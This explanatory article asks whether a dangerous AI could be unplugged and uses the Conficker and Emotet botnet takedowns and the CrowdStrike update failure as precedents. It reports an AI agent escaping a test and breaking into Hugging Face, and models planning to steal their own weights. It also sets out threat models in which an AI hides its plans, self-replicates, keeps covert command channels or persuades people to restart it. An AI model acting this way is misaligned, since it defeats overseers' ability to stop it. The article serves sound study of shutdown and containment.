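# What botnet takedowns and mass software updates show about halting AI

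## How botnets, software updates and AI models are controlled from a distance

Governments and AI companies are working out how they would stop an AI system that behaved dangerously, and the simplest proposal is to switch it off. Officials at the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office asked Oliver Sourbut, a writer on AI risk whom they had invited in, "If it gets too dangerous, can we just unplug it?" Two members of the US Congress have since introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut a model down, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). They did so a day after OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, admitted in July 2026 that one of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The UK government has rejected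 calls for such a switch, Hale (2026) reported in September in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*.

Sourbut published his answer to the officials as *Can't we just unplug it?* In it he names six properties that can make a system hard to switch off:

- Rapidity: the system gains power faster than people can react, even if they have access to the switch.
- Imperceptibility: people fail to notice the gain in power, or the harmful ends it serves, until late.
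- Robustness: the system has spare parts or copies, so anyone who wants to stop it must find and disable each one.
- Dependence: other things that people value rest on the system, so stopping it does damage, and those who would lose by it resist.
- Defence: the system can act against people who try to disable it, for instance by hacking or propaganda, or can deter them from trying.
- Expansionism: the system copies itself or grows, which people tend to overlook at first and which then escalates.

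A system with enough of any one of these is already hard to unplug. Sourbut discussed only the mechanics, not whether an AI would have a motive to resist, and judged that the AI systems of the time lacked the software skill to arrange their own redundancy. The July agents came closer to having that skill. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes several of them working together to compromise Hugging Face, though that is different from keeping spare copies of a model running on other people's machines.

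None of the six properties is unique to AI, and people have far more experience of stopping other software. The cases used to answer the officials' question therefore come from other software. Conficker was a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, and defenders never eradicated it. Emotet was a criminal network that police removed through its own control servers. CrowdStrike is a security company whose faulty update crashed computers around the world in July 2024. In each case, one party tried to remotely change what software did on many machines that belonged to others.

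### How an infected computer gets its orders

A botnet is a network of infected computers controlled by someone other than their owners. The largest contain millions of machines. Operators use them to send spam, fake clicks on advertisements, spread ransomware, or flood a target with traffic until it fails. According to *Zero Botnets* (Kepner, Bernays and colleagues, 2021), a report for Harvard's Belfer Center, a computer taken over by hostile software reports in and waits for instructions. It reports to a command-and-control server, from which infected computers fetch orders or new code. Operators differ in how they let infected computers find this server.

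In the simplest design, the hostile software carries the address of a fixed server. New bots (infected computers) connect to the server, which records them in a database, tracks their status and sends them commands that the owner picks from a list. The server lets the owner monitor the whole network, but it also gives defenders a single target. *Software Vulnerabilities, Banking Threats, Botnets and Malware Self-Protection Technologies* (2011) says that putting the server out of action neutralises the entire network. This is slightly overstated, because the hostile software remains on every machine. The machines will reconnect if the owner regains control of the address or wrote a reserve address into the code.

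Malware authors got round this weakness with domain generation, in which infected computers compute a new list of web addresses each day to contact for orders. A domain name leads nowhere until somebody registers it and points it at a particular machine. The program feeds the current date into a formula to get a list of names, then looks them up until one leads to a live server. The operator runs the same formula in advance and registers one of the names. *Command & Control* (2014), a review of malware techniques, gives the example of Conficker, a worm that computed 250 names from the date and tried all of them every three hours.

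Anyone who wants to shut the operator out must hold all 250 of each day's domain names, or about 91,000 in a year, while the operator needs only one name on one day. *Intercepting Hail Hydra* (2020) gives a higher typical figure, with thousands of names needed to silence a botnet for one day.

Defenders can use the formula too. It always yields the same names from the same input, so a defender who extracts it from a captured copy of the malware can compute the names and register them before the operator does. The defender then points those names at a sinkhole, a server that defenders run to receive connections from infected computers. Operators who were slow to register their names have lost whole botnets to outsiders, according to *Tracking and Characterizing Botnets Using Automatically Generated Domains* (2013). Some malware writers responded by feeding the formula something nobody can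 know in advance, such as the day's trending topics on Twitter. The look-ups also help defenders find infected machines, because a computer that asks for many non-existent names stands out from its neighbours. *Survey and Analysis of DNS Filtering Components* (2024) reports that filters trained on the structure of such names can catch one that appears only once.

Peer-to-peer botnets have no central server. Each infected machine keeps a list of several neighbours and passes on to them any command it receives, so an operator with access to one machine can control them all, and defenders have no single address to seize. *Analyzing The Mirai IoT Botnet and Its Recent Variants* (2025) also describes a hybrid in which some infected machines act as servers, the rest refuse incoming connections, and the traffic between them is encrypted. In exchange for this resilience, the operator has a poorer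 view of the network than a central server would give.

### How a vendor's update reaches the machine

Ordinary software also takes instructions from a distance. Vendors send new code or settings to installed software through an update channel. The channel relies on an agent, which here means a small program that runs in the background, often with wide powers over the computer. When the vendor has a new file ready, it signs the file with a secret key and places it on its servers. Only the key's holder can produce the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The agent contacts the servers at intervals or keeps a connection open. When it finds a newer file, it downloads the file, checks the signature and applies the update. In many products, this happens without any action by the computer's owner.

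Security companies deliberately send out updates quickly because protection against a new attack loses value with every hour of delay. CrowdStrike sent out its flawed file this way, and *A risky trade-off made CrowdStrike's outage so devastating* (Goldman, 2024) reported the crashes the same day.

Botnets and software update channels serve different purposes but work alike. A program on someone's computer contacts another machine, downloads what is there and runs it. In a peer-to-peer botnet, that machine is another infected computer instead of a central server. Because computer owners agree to updates but not to botnets, a vendor can keep the same public address for years, while a botnet's operator has to hide or keep moving. Signatures don't fully distinguish the two, because some malware authors also sign their commands.

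Whoever can answer a program when it calls in, and send a message it will accept, can control it. If a botnet's machines obey only signed orders, someone who seizes its server without the signing key can stop orders from reaching them but cannot command them. No message reaches a computer that is off, offline or no longer calling in.

### What "stopping" can mean

When people say that somebody stopped a botnet, or could stop an AI, they may have quite different results in mind.

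A botnet takedown seizes or blocks the remote point that sends the botnet its orders. The program stays on the infected machines and keeps doing anything it does without orders, such as spreading to other machines.

Changing the code means using the program's own channel to send it a message that disables or replaces it. The sender must control the remote point and may need the secret key for the program to accept the message.

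Removing the copies means clearing the software off each machine, which is called remediation when the software is unwanted. It requires access to every computer, through either the control channel or the owner.

Any of these can succeed while the others fail. A vendor that withdraws a bad file from its servers protects only the computers that have not yet downloaded it. Kepner and colleagues list sinkholing the servers and repairing the infected machines as separate steps of a takedown effort that lasts months or years, so an operator can lose control of a botnet long before the last machine is repaired. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) makes a similar distinction between containing a rogue AI and neutralising it completely. It warns that between the two, the AI would probably not make itself known, and people would be strongly tempted to restore the infrastructure they had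 disabled.

### Where AI models run

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model. Who can stop the model depends first on where the file is.

The strongest models that people use on their phones are hosted, meaning that they run on computers the provider controls and users reach them over the internet. Switching off the phone therefore does nothing to the model, as *Can we just pull the plug?* points out on the If Anyone Builds It site, the companion to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the danger of superhuman AI. The provider may be able to stop the model by cutting the servers' power or network connection, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?*. Axios objects that a strong system runs across many computers, with "no single plug to pull".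 This is less of an obstacle for a hosted model, because one company or its landlord controls all those computers. Whether the company would want to switch off its own income is a separate question, and the one If Anyone Builds It emphasizes most.

In November 2026 OpenAI announced *Control Room*, a central system for halting research jobs that use its models. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that each job gets an identity number. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. Once a monitoring system cancels the number, the job stops getting output within 35 seconds, by OpenAI's own figure. If Control Room fails, every request is refused.

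This reverses the default in botnets and update channels, where a program keeps running if it receives no answer. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, suggested to Hall that manufacturers could build the same rule into datacentre chips, which would stop working unless they received a message every minute.

An open-weight model is one whose maker has published the weights for anyone to download and run. A copy on someone else's computer does not need to contact the maker, so there is no remote point of control to seize and no channel for sending a correction unless the person running the copy sets one up. The maker can delete the download page, but existing copies remain. The maker is in the same position if the weights are stolen, except that it may not know who has them.

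The thief could be a person or, in a scenario that *If Anyone Builds It* warns of, the AI itself, which might find refuge in a rogue state's datacentre or run smaller copies of itself on stolen computers. When an AI agent starts a working copy of itself on another machine, this is called self-replication. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) says it is relatively straightforward to shut down AI systems that remain in datacentres, but leaves open whether anyone could shut down a system spread widely over personal computers. It suggests studying measures for that event, including switching off parts of the electrical grid.

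### What an AI agent consists of

A model on its own only turns input into output. An AI agent adds an ordinary program that calls the model repeatedly. The program sends the model a task and a record of what has happened so far, and the model returns text that includes a next step, such as opening a file or sending an email. The program carries out that step, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. The program also needs access, such as passwords, accounts and a network connection, to act on anything outside itself. It may run on a customer's laptop while the model runs in a datacentre on another continent.

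Each of these parts offers a place to intervene. CrowdStrike now sells an AI Kill Switch that stops the agent's program where it runs, keeps it from restarting and cuts its network access, according to Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells a switch that blocks the agent's credentials. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has advised that stopping the agent's own processes may not be enough, and that emergency controls may have to cut the link between agents and the machines that run their models, as Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* reports. The provider of a hosted model can cut that link, but an agent that uses downloaded weights may run on the same computer as its model, which leaves the provider no link to cut.

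Stopping every part of an AI agent doesn't undo what it has already done. If it has sent a payment instruction to a bank's system, the payment may go through after the agent has stopped. More generally, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that the simple case for an off switch assumes people can identify the dangerous activity in time, trace it to components they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. Those who argue from botnets and software updates disagree mostly about whether people can reach the components and whether interrupting them would create a greater hazard.

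Some people argue from Conficker that nobody can recall software once it runs on enough machines belonging to others, and that the same would be true of an AI that had spread. Others argue from Emotet that whoever controls the servers can stop the network, and that the strongest AI models run on servers with known owners. A third group argues from CrowdStrike that a switch able to stop everything at once is itself dangerous, because a single error or intruder could trigger it.

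## Conficker and the view that widespread software cannot be recalled

In response to people who would pull the plug on a dangerous AI, the If Anyone Builds It site notes that AI companies have already watched models make plans to steal their own weights. Each time, the companies found a reason to dismiss the incident, either that the model was too incompetent to succeed or that the test was too contrived to count. An AI smarter than people would have good reason to hide its plans until it could carry them out. By the time its operators noticed, it "could have code running elsewhere on the internet".

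Once an AI is running on other people's machines, its provider's off switch no longer matters much, and stopping it depends on whether anyone can remove the software from those machines. Some people argue from the history of malware that widespread software cannot be recalled. They note that copies of published weights soon appear on file-sharing networks and in private cloud storage. Some malware hid among a computer's ordinary files, and an AI could pass for a routine data-analysis job in a cloud service. Other malware kept several ways to contact its operator, and an AI could do the same through email accounts or a blockchain. People opened infected attachments despite repeated warnings, and an AI might persuade someone to restart it after a shutdown. The precedents cited for this view run from the Morris worm of 1988 to WannaCry and include Conficker.

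Conficker is a good test of the view because the worm survived even though the defenders had many advantages. Microsoft had published a patch before the worm existed. Researchers soon worked out how the worm got its instructions, rival companies cooperated, and the author fell silent within five months.

### The patch and the worm

On 23 October 2008 Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in a Windows service that accepts requests from other computers. The flaw was a buffer overflow, which Piscitello (2010) explains in *Conficker Summary and Review*, a report for ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's naming system. An attacker sends a program more data than it has memory for, and the excess, which can include the attacker's own code, spills into neighbouring memory. On older versions of Windows the attack needed no password and no action by the user. Microsoft usually issues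 patches on the second Tuesday of the month, but it released this one outside that schedule because attack code was already circulating and a worm could use the flaw to spread.

The worm appeared four weeks later. For most of 20 November, SRI International, a research institute, counted about 3,000 infected machines an hour probing its monitoring network, nearly all of them carrying older malware. By nine the next morning, it was counting 115,000 an hour. These figures appear in the Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security that draws on interviews with 15 of the people who fought the worm.

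A patch protects only the computers whose owners install it. The security firm Qualys estimated that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the Conficker patch in January 2009. Millions of people ran counterfeit copies of Windows and tended to avoid updates, although Microsoft offered security updates for most pirated copies too. On 29 December 2008, Conficker's author released version B, which also spread through USB sticks and shared folders with guessable passwords, and could reach patched computers that way. Employees sometimes reinfected cleaned company networks by plugging in old USB sticks.

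Conficker also made repair harder by switching off Windows Automatic Update and Windows Defender, interfering with the restore points owners could have used to roll back their computers, and blocking the websites of security companies. Infected machines thus lost the update channel through which Microsoft could have cleaned them. Microsoft issued a removal tool on 11 January 2009, but it could not help people who didn't or couldn't update.

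### Registering the names first

The worm's own channel was easier to attack. It relied on a daily list of 250 domain names, which version A spread over five top-level domains (the endings of web addresses, such as .com or .info). Version B generated a different list of 250 and used eight endings, including China's .cn. Researchers recovered the formulas behind both lists and could begin registering the names before the worm's author did.

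A small firm called Support Intelligence started registering Conficker's domain names at its own expense, 500 a day. Microsoft's account, which forms the body of CircleID's *The Story of Conficker and the Industry Response*, puts the price of commercial registration at thousands of dollars a day for as long as the worm lasted. In late January 2009 the defenders turned to ICANN and to the registries, each of which keeps the list of names under one ending, such as .com. ICANN agreed to waive its fees, which nobody had asked it to do before. The registries could block names at the source, at far lower cost. China's registry agreed quickly, though the defenders had expected trouble there. On 12 February the Conficker Working Group announced itself, with every Conficker name for the next ten days already registered, and Microsoft offered $250,000 for information leading to the author's arrest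 and conviction.

The group pointed the domain names at six sinkholes. Each infected machine that connected revealed its internet address, so the group could count the infections and tell internet providers about them. The group could not order the machines to delete the worm, because Conficker accepted only signed code and presumably only its author held the key. Some members feared that a skilled attacker or a government might, with considerable effort, bypass this protection and hijack the botnet.

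Blocking domain names affected people with no connection to the worm. The worm's formula sometimes produced a name that somebody already owned. Millions of infected machines were due to contact one owned by Southwest Airlines on 13 March, so the airline pointed the name at a sinkhole. In a few cases the group took down a legitimate site by mistake and restored it when the owner complained.

### Version C and its arithmetic

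Four days after the announcement, a revised version B appeared that could receive updates without looking up a domain name. Version C (D in Microsoft's reports, whose labels run one letter ahead) followed within weeks. From 1 April 2009, each machine infected with version C would generate 50,000 domain names a day across about 110 top-level domains, most of them belonging to individual countries, and would try only 500 of those names.

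Because each machine tried only 500 of the day's 50,000 names, a name the defenders missed would reach only some of the machines. Suppose the defenders block 49,999 names and the author registers the one they missed. A machine that picks its 500 at random has a 1% chance of including that name. If this happens every day, the chance that a given machine finds none of the missed names in 30 days is 0.99^30, or about 0.74, so about 26% of the machines would reach the author within a month.

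The share of infected machines that reach at least one missed name is 1 − 0.99^(m × d), where m is the number of names missed each day and d is the number of days. With ten missed names a day, the share after 30 days is about 95%, even though the defenders have blocked 99.98% of the list. Under versions A and B, every infected machine online that day could reach a single missed name, but there were only 500 names a day to watch. Version C reduced the damage from one missed name but made it very hard to block them all, since the defenders had to deal with more than 18 million names a year.

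The defenders also had to persuade more than a hundred registries to block the domain names, and ICANN had never tried to coordinate all the country registries in an emergency. Some registries wanted a court order first, and one accused ICANN of threatening it. According to Microsoft, all 110 were cooperating by 1 April. According to the Rendon Group, the vast majority cooperated, but a few objected that the request would break their national rules. The difference matters because, if the names were spread evenly across the top-level domains, one registry's refusal would leave about 450 names a day open. If Conficker's author registered all of those, he would reach about 99% of the machines in a single day, and 69 would be enough to reach half.

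Piscitello concluded that blocking domain names at the registries does not scale, because the malware's author can lengthen the list of domains with far less effort than defenders need to cover it. Some members of the working group suspected that the long list was a decoy meant to wear them out. Version C machines could also find one another and pass on signed code over a peer-to-peer network, which registries could not block.

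### What the working group achieved

Nothing happened on 1 April. The Rendon Group reports that the defenders had blocked every domain name for that day. But Conficker's author had already moved some machines to version C on 5 March, and more on 10 and 17 March, when the defenders mistakenly failed to register two domain names. In all, nearly a million machines switched to version C.

A week after the anticlimax, the author used the peer-to-peer network to send those machines version E. Scientific American reported that it installed one program that sent spam and another that displayed false virus warnings every few minutes and offered a $50 cure, payable by credit card. Version E removed itself on 3 May and left version C behind. Nobody has recorded an order from the author since.

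Members of the working group regard keeping the botnet out of its author's hands as their main success. That is fair for versions A and B, which made up most of the botnet and which the author never recovered after March. It is less fair for version C, because the author got around the group's block on its domain names, used the machines for a month and then stopped. The review is also partly a self-assessment, since the members interviewed for it corrected the draft.

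They were blunter about their failure to get infected computers cleaned. A year after the worm appeared, between five and thirteen million computers still carried version A or B. The range is wide because the sinkholes record internet addresses, and many computers can share one address while one computer can use many addresses over time. Version C was smaller and declined faster, from over a million addresses in April 2009 to between 300,000 and 400,000 in December. Its size was also disputed. eWeek's *Conficker Infection Analysis Turns Spotlight on Number of Compromises* reported that Kaspersky Lab, a security company, had found only 200,652 addresses active in the peer-to-peer network over 24 hours.

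Meanwhile, the worm could spread without receiving commands. In May 2009 the security company Symantec estimated that it was infecting 50,000 machines a day, some of them for a second time. The Honeynet Project, a group of volunteer security researchers, wrote a program to vaccinate computers after several organisations reported that machines they had cleaned were reinfected when they restarted.

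This left the group with an open-ended commitment. Registries asked how long they would have to keep blocking domain names, and some eventually stopped blocking version C's. Those involved remembered that a similar effort against the Srizbi botnet had collapsed within weeks for lack of money. By the time of the review, the defenders had blocked several million names and intended to continue as long as infected machines remained.

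### Six years of sinkhole records

The sinkholes also produced an unusually good record of how fast people clean up their computers. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) used this record to study the effect of national clean-up campaigns. Most records of infected machines depend on what both attackers and defenders do. Conficker's attackers had left and the patches were all out by early 2009, so changes in the numbers mostly reflected how much cleaning people did.

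The records cover February 2009 to September 2014. The three researchers, all at Delft University of Technology, chose 62 countries, made up of OECD and EU members plus others with many infections. A German household's internet address typically changed every 24 hours, while a Dutch one could stay the same for months, so counting a week's addresses would have made Germany look far worse than it was. They therefore counted the distinct addresses seen in an average hour and divided by each country's number of broadband subscribers. They left out India, where providers put many customers behind one address, and Malaysia, whose records had long gaps.

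They then fitted a curve with two parts to each country:

- Before the peak: bots(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))
- After the peak: bots(t) = H × e^(−γ(t − t_P))

In the growth phase, r is the growth rate, K is the ceiling that the infection approaches as it runs out of vulnerable machines, and t₀ is the midpoint of the rise. The number peaks at height H at time t_P, then falls by a constant proportion each week, set by γ. The curves fit closely, with R² (the share of the variation a curve accounts for) of at least 0.95 in every country.

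Conficker infections in most countries peaked around the end of 2010, about two years after the patch. At the peak, infected addresses ranged from 0.01% to over 1% of subscribers. The median decay rate, γ, was 0.009 a week, which is a decline of 37% a year. Declines ranged from 23% a year in the slowest countries to over 50% in the fastest. At the median rate, a botnet takes about a year and a half to halve and almost five years to lose nine-tenths of its machines.

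By late 2011, Australia, Germany, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands had government-supported clean-up centres that collected records of infections, passed them to internet providers and helped customers remove the malware. Asghari and colleagues found that the centres had no visible effect on how fast Conficker grew, how high it peaked or how fast it declined. A test comparing rates of decline in countries with and without centres gave a p-value of 0.54, meaning that if the centres made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. With so few countries in one group, the test could easily have missed a modest benefit, but it would probably have detected a large one.

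Most of the infected machines were on the networks of ordinary internet providers, which the centres dealt with, and participants in the German and Dutch programmes confirmed that they had passed on the Conficker records. The providers may not have acted on them, since the working group had already neutralised the botnet and contacting customers costs money. Two North American providers that did contact customers told the researchers that some ignored repeated notices and others were soon infected again. Both providers had comparatively low infection peaks, though, and so did Finland, which had run a notification system since 2005. The study is therefore weak evidence that cleaning is impossible, and better evidence that it goes slowly when nobody feels much urgency.

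A country's level of computing development and its rate of software piracy mattered far more than whether it had a national anti-botnet centre. Together, the two factors explained 78% of the variation in peak infections, after allowing for how many people used vulnerable versions of Windows. Countries with high piracy had peaks about 5.5 times as high as countries with low piracy and similar development. In many countries the botnet shrank more slowly than the use of Windows XP and Vista did, so people with infected computers were replacing or upgrading them more slowly than everyone else. The researchers concluded that automatic updates, which Conficker disabled on the machines it infected, are among the strongest tools against botnets when they are on by default and open to unlicensed copies.

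### The remaining machines

About a million machines still had the worm when the study appeared in 2015. Slashdot's *Cleaning Up Botnets Takes Years, May Never Be Completed* quotes Asghari as saying of their owners, "They might remain infected forever". Joe Stewart, a malware researcher who had belonged to the working group, told eWeek that many owners had old and often pirated computers, had turned off Windows updates and had no motivation to fix anything. He expected the problem to last until the machines stopped working.

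The count kept falling, but slowly. Nearly seven years after the outbreak, DomainTools reported that over 700,000 infected addresses were routinely calling in. *Report Details Why the Conficker Botnet Was Abandoned* (Bekker, 2019) put the July 2019 estimate at as many as 500,000 Windows systems. If the million machines of 2015 had declined by 37% a year, roughly 150,000 would have been left by July 2019. The two estimates may come from different methods, but together they suggest that the last machines are the hardest to clean.

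Dark Reading's *Conficker* reports that the security company Trend Micro's detections of the worm rose from about 290,000 in 2015 to 300,000 in 2016 and 330,000 for 2017 up to the time of its report. These detections count the times the company's software blocked the worm, not the number of infected machines. They are mostly a sign that infected machines elsewhere were still trying to spread it.

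### From the worm to AI

People who hold this view infer that an AI would be harder to recall than Conficker was. The worm was a fixed program that could not change unless its author sent new code. An AI agent capable of self-replication might notice that someone was studying it, choose a better hiding place or argue with the computer's owner, none of which Conficker could do. Defenders might also have no patch ready and no formula to decode. They argue that if the whole security industry could not clear a worm from machines whose owners had every reason to want it gone, nobody should count on clearing an AI from machines whose owners might not know about it or might want to keep it.

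The usual reply is that the defenders' goal was to cut off the worm's orders, not to clear the infected machines, and that they lost little by leaving the remnant to decay. Prince (2010), in *Conficker*, reported that in April 2010 Mikko Hypponen of the security company F-Secure called Conficker a "headless botnet", meaning millions of computers with nobody giving them orders. The feared attacks on infrastructure never came. Some researchers told the Rendon Group that other malware of the time did far more tangible damage through spam and identity theft. Bekker describes the worm's only use as a "low-yield scareware campaign".

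Conficker did much less harm than people had feared, but the harm was not trivial. The British, French and German armed forces all had infected computers. In 2011 the FBI and foreign police arrested several members of a $72 million ring that sold fake antivirus software to nearly a million buyers. Asghari and colleagues link the ring to Conficker, but Conficker cannot account for all the buyers, because only about a million addresses ever carried the version that showed the fake warnings. Machines still infected with Conficker were also open to other attackers. In late 2014, 15% of the addresses infected with GameOver Zeus, a newer and more dangerous botnet, also appeared in the Conficker records, although shared addresses may inflate that overlap.

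A harder problem for the reply is that the worm's makers chose not to use it. The journalist Mark Bowden, whose account Bekker summarises, thinks that Ukrainian criminals built the botnet for theft, that it grew far larger than they intended, and that the attention made it too risky to use. The working group helped create that attention. But machines infected with version C could still take signed code from one another after April 2009, and no one had closed that route. Makers with less to fear from the police might have used it.

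Cutting off commands would not work against every kind of AI. Without orders, Conficker kept copying itself but did little else, because its author had put off deciding what to do with the infected machines. An AI agent cut off from its hosted model would be just as idle, but one running on its own copy of the weights would not need to wait for orders.

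## Emotet and the view that whoever holds the servers can stop the network

Conficker's defenders could block orders to the worm but could not send their own, because they lacked the author's signing key. People who are more hopeful about stopping AI point to Emotet, a botnet that police took over from its operators. In their view, whoever controls a botnet's command servers can order its machines to stop. The machines contact the servers on their own, so no one has to find them or persuade their owners to install a patch.

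The argument is stronger when applied to AI. Emotet's operators hid their servers and scattered them across many countries. The companies that host the strongest AI models are known, courts have authority over them, and nobody has to remove the models from users' machines. If police could stop a network that criminals had designed to survive a takedown, a company should be able to stop a model on its own computers.

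### A network for hire

Emotet appeared in 2014 as a program for stealing bank logins. Its operators later sold access to infected computers to other criminals, who installed their own malware. The buyers included the operators of TrickBot, another botnet, and of the ransomware Ryuk. According to *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021), a joint statement by the EU's judicial agency Eurojust and its police agency Europol, Emotet spread through emails with Word documents attached. The documents might pose as invoices, shipping notices or information about COVID-19. If recipients enabled macros, which are small programs inside a document, hidden code installed Emotet.

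In 2017 Emotet disabled a North Carolina school district's network for about two weeks and cost the district more than $1.4 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*. German authorities put the damage in Germany at €14.5 million at least.

### Three layers of servers

The fullest official account of the network is in the FBI's *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (2021), in which an agent asked a court to authorise part of the operation against Emotet. Emotet had three tiers of servers. The first was mostly hacked web servers whose owners seem not to have known, and the criminals rented the other two. The first two tiers passed encrypted traffic back and forth, and the third held the control panels from which the operators sent instructions.

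Each copy of the malware carried a list of dozens of first-tier servers and, roughly every 15 minutes, tried them in turn until one answered. The list held numerical internet addresses rather than domain names, so defenders had no names to register and no registry to ask for help. *Gefangen im Netz* (Bertram 2022), a talk by one of the Frankfurt prosecutors, describes the list as constantly changing. Losing a few first-tier servers did the operators little harm, since the malware moved on to the next address and the rented servers behind them stayed hidden.

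### How the police got in

The German investigation began in August 2018. Bertram traces it to a server in Brazil that was distributing Emotet-related malware and whose logs anyone could read. The logs led to a machine in Germany, which was a dead end, but police analysis of the malware produced better leads, and investigators then tapped many servers.

Tapping let the police watch but not interfere. According to Computable, a Dutch technology magazine, the gang then moved two of its three main servers from Russia to the Netherlands, where the law allows police to hack into computers in serious cases. Officers broke in remotely at night, when the criminals were less active, and could then see how the gang started new campaigns and ran the botnet. If the gang had left those servers in Russia, the police would have needed another way in. The case is therefore good evidence of what someone who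 holds the servers can do, but weaker evidence that police can count on gaining control of them.

On 26 January 2021, police and prosecutors from the United States, Canada and six European countries, including Germany, the Netherlands and Ukraine, acted together against Emotet. Eurojust said they took the network down "from the inside". British police put the number of servers taken offline at about 700 (WeLiveSecurity, 2021). German officials seized 17 servers in Germany. In Ukraine, police searched a suspected operator's premises and took control of the infrastructure from there, according to Born City's *German BKA initiate a takedown of Emotet malware infrastructure* (2021), which paraphrases Germany's federal police, the BKA.

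Police could not seize every first-tier server. Some were in countries that would not cooperate in time, and some hosting companies might have warned the gang. If an infected machine reached one of those servers, the gang might regain control of the machine. *Taking Down Emotet*, an account by Team Cymru, a security company that took part, describes how the company gave network operators a list of the servers police could not seize and asked them to block traffic to those addresses. When an infected machine could not reach a blocked server, it would try the next address on its list, and would sooner or later reach a server that police held.

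Team Cymru expected perhaps 65% of the networks to help, but all but two of those it invited took part. One would not act without legal papers, and the other had frozen all changes during the COVID-19 lockdowns. Team Cymru then saw the number of working first-tier servers fall from over 100 to zero. A public tracker that Krebs on Security (2021) consulted still listed 20 servers online, down from 98, but the police may have been running some of them.

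### Why the infected machines accepted the police file

Emotet's developers designed it to update itself. An infected machine that checked in could download a newer version and run it, as ordinary software does through its update channel. The police used this routine by replacing the waiting Emotet file on the captured servers with one of their own. The infected machines downloaded it during what the Justice Department calls "an already-programmed Emotet update".

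The police had access to the servers the gang used to send out its own updates, so their file reached the malware through the usual channel and evidently passed any checks the malware made.

The police file changed the malware's encryption keys and replaced the list of the gang's servers with a list of police servers. The gang could no longer communicate with the machine, even from a server the police had missed. The FBI agent described the police servers as a dead end. They recorded each machine's internet address and relayed nothing. The BKA sent the German addresses to the national IT security office, which asked internet providers to tell their customers.

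The Dutch police announced that they had put an update on central servers in the Netherlands, and Europol later confirmed that Germany's BKA had led the removal. Both accounts can be true if the Germans prepared the file and the Dutch distributed it. The US affidavit specifies that foreign officers, not FBI agents, replaced the file, which suggests how delicate it was to change software on other people's computers.

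Hasherezade and Segura, researchers at the security company Malwarebytes, analyzed the file. Much of it behaved like normal Emotet. It installed itself under a random name, set itself to run whenever the computer started and then connected to a server for instructions, so it could work on newly infected computers as well as those already infected. When the researchers infected a test machine through a malicious document, the machine downloaded the police version and connected to a police server.

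### The removal date

The file also contained a routine to uninstall itself on a set date. The first researcher to report the routine gave the date as 25 March 2021, but it was 25 April. The code stored the month as 3 and counted months from zero, so 3 meant April.

The program kept checking the computer's own clock and ran the removal routine once the date had passed. A machine that received the file after that date would run the routine immediately. Once a machine had the file, it needed no further message, so it could remove Emotet on time even if it had lost its connection or the police had switched off their servers. This partly solves the problem that orders can't reach an offline computer, but only for machines that had been online long enough to fetch the file.

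SearchSecurity asked the BKA why it had waited three months to uninstall Emotet, as reported in *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police*. A spokesperson pointed to an earlier statement that police needed to identify the affected computers, both to secure evidence and to let owners clean them fully. Removing Emotet immediately would have erased the most obvious sign that a computer might also contain worse malware.

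The routine that ran on 25 April only partly uninstalled Emotet. It deleted the Windows service and the registry entry that made Emotet start automatically, tried and failed to move the file to a temporary folder, and shut the program down. Bertram says the gang's original file stayed in quarantine on each computer. Nine days before the routine ran, the BKA had published a search pattern to help owners find what was left. The police had stopped the program from running, but owners still had to clean up the rest.

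### How many machines the police reached

The published figures for Emotet's size range from 50,000 to 1.6 million because they count different things.

| Figure | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| About 1.6 million | U.S. Department of Justice | Internet addresses worldwide that appeared infected at some time between 1 April 2020 and 17 January 2021 |
| Over 1 million | Dutch police | Infected computers worldwide known to the Dutch investigation |
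| Over 50,000 | BKA | Computers redirected to the police servers |
| Over 45,000 | FBI | The part of the 1.6 million that appeared to be in the United States and still infected |
| About 2,000 | FBI | Computers in the United States that had received the police file by 19 February 2021 |

SecurityWeek's *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation* reported that the malware was being removed from roughly a million computers on 25 April. The BKA's own count of fifty thousand, about 3% of 1.6 million, does not support this. Most of the 1.6 million had probably left the network before the takedown, since that figure covers more than nine months in which owners cleaned or replaced computers. Counting addresses can also inflate the total, as it did with Conficker.

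The American figures are harder to explain away. The affidavit described 45,000 computers as currently infected, yet only about 2,000, or roughly 4%, had fetched the file in more than three weeks. A machine that checks in every 15 minutes should have fetched it on the first day. Some may have been switched off, and some of the 45,000 addresses may have been out of date. But the agent asked for another two weeks because thousands of American computers known to have been infected had still not received the file.

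Even the number of machines that downloaded the police file is only an upper limit on the number that removed Emotet. Jérôme Segura told Duo, a security company that runs a news site, that some antivirus products might have quarantined the file before the date it was set to remove Emotet. The operation clearly cut the gang off from its network, but it is much less certain how much of the network it cleaned.

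### Emotet's return

A researcher who took part in the takedown told WIRED that the team had found and taken all of the gang's backups. "It's going to be very hard for them to recover," the researcher said, as quoted in ASIS International's *Global Law Enforcement Effort Takes Down EMOTET*. But John Fokker, a former Dutch cybercrime investigator, told CyberScoop reporter Lyngaas that a takedown's success often depends more on detaining the main people than on seizing their equipment. In April, Mariya Grozdanova of the security company Redscan warned through Duo that some of the operators were still free and might regroup.

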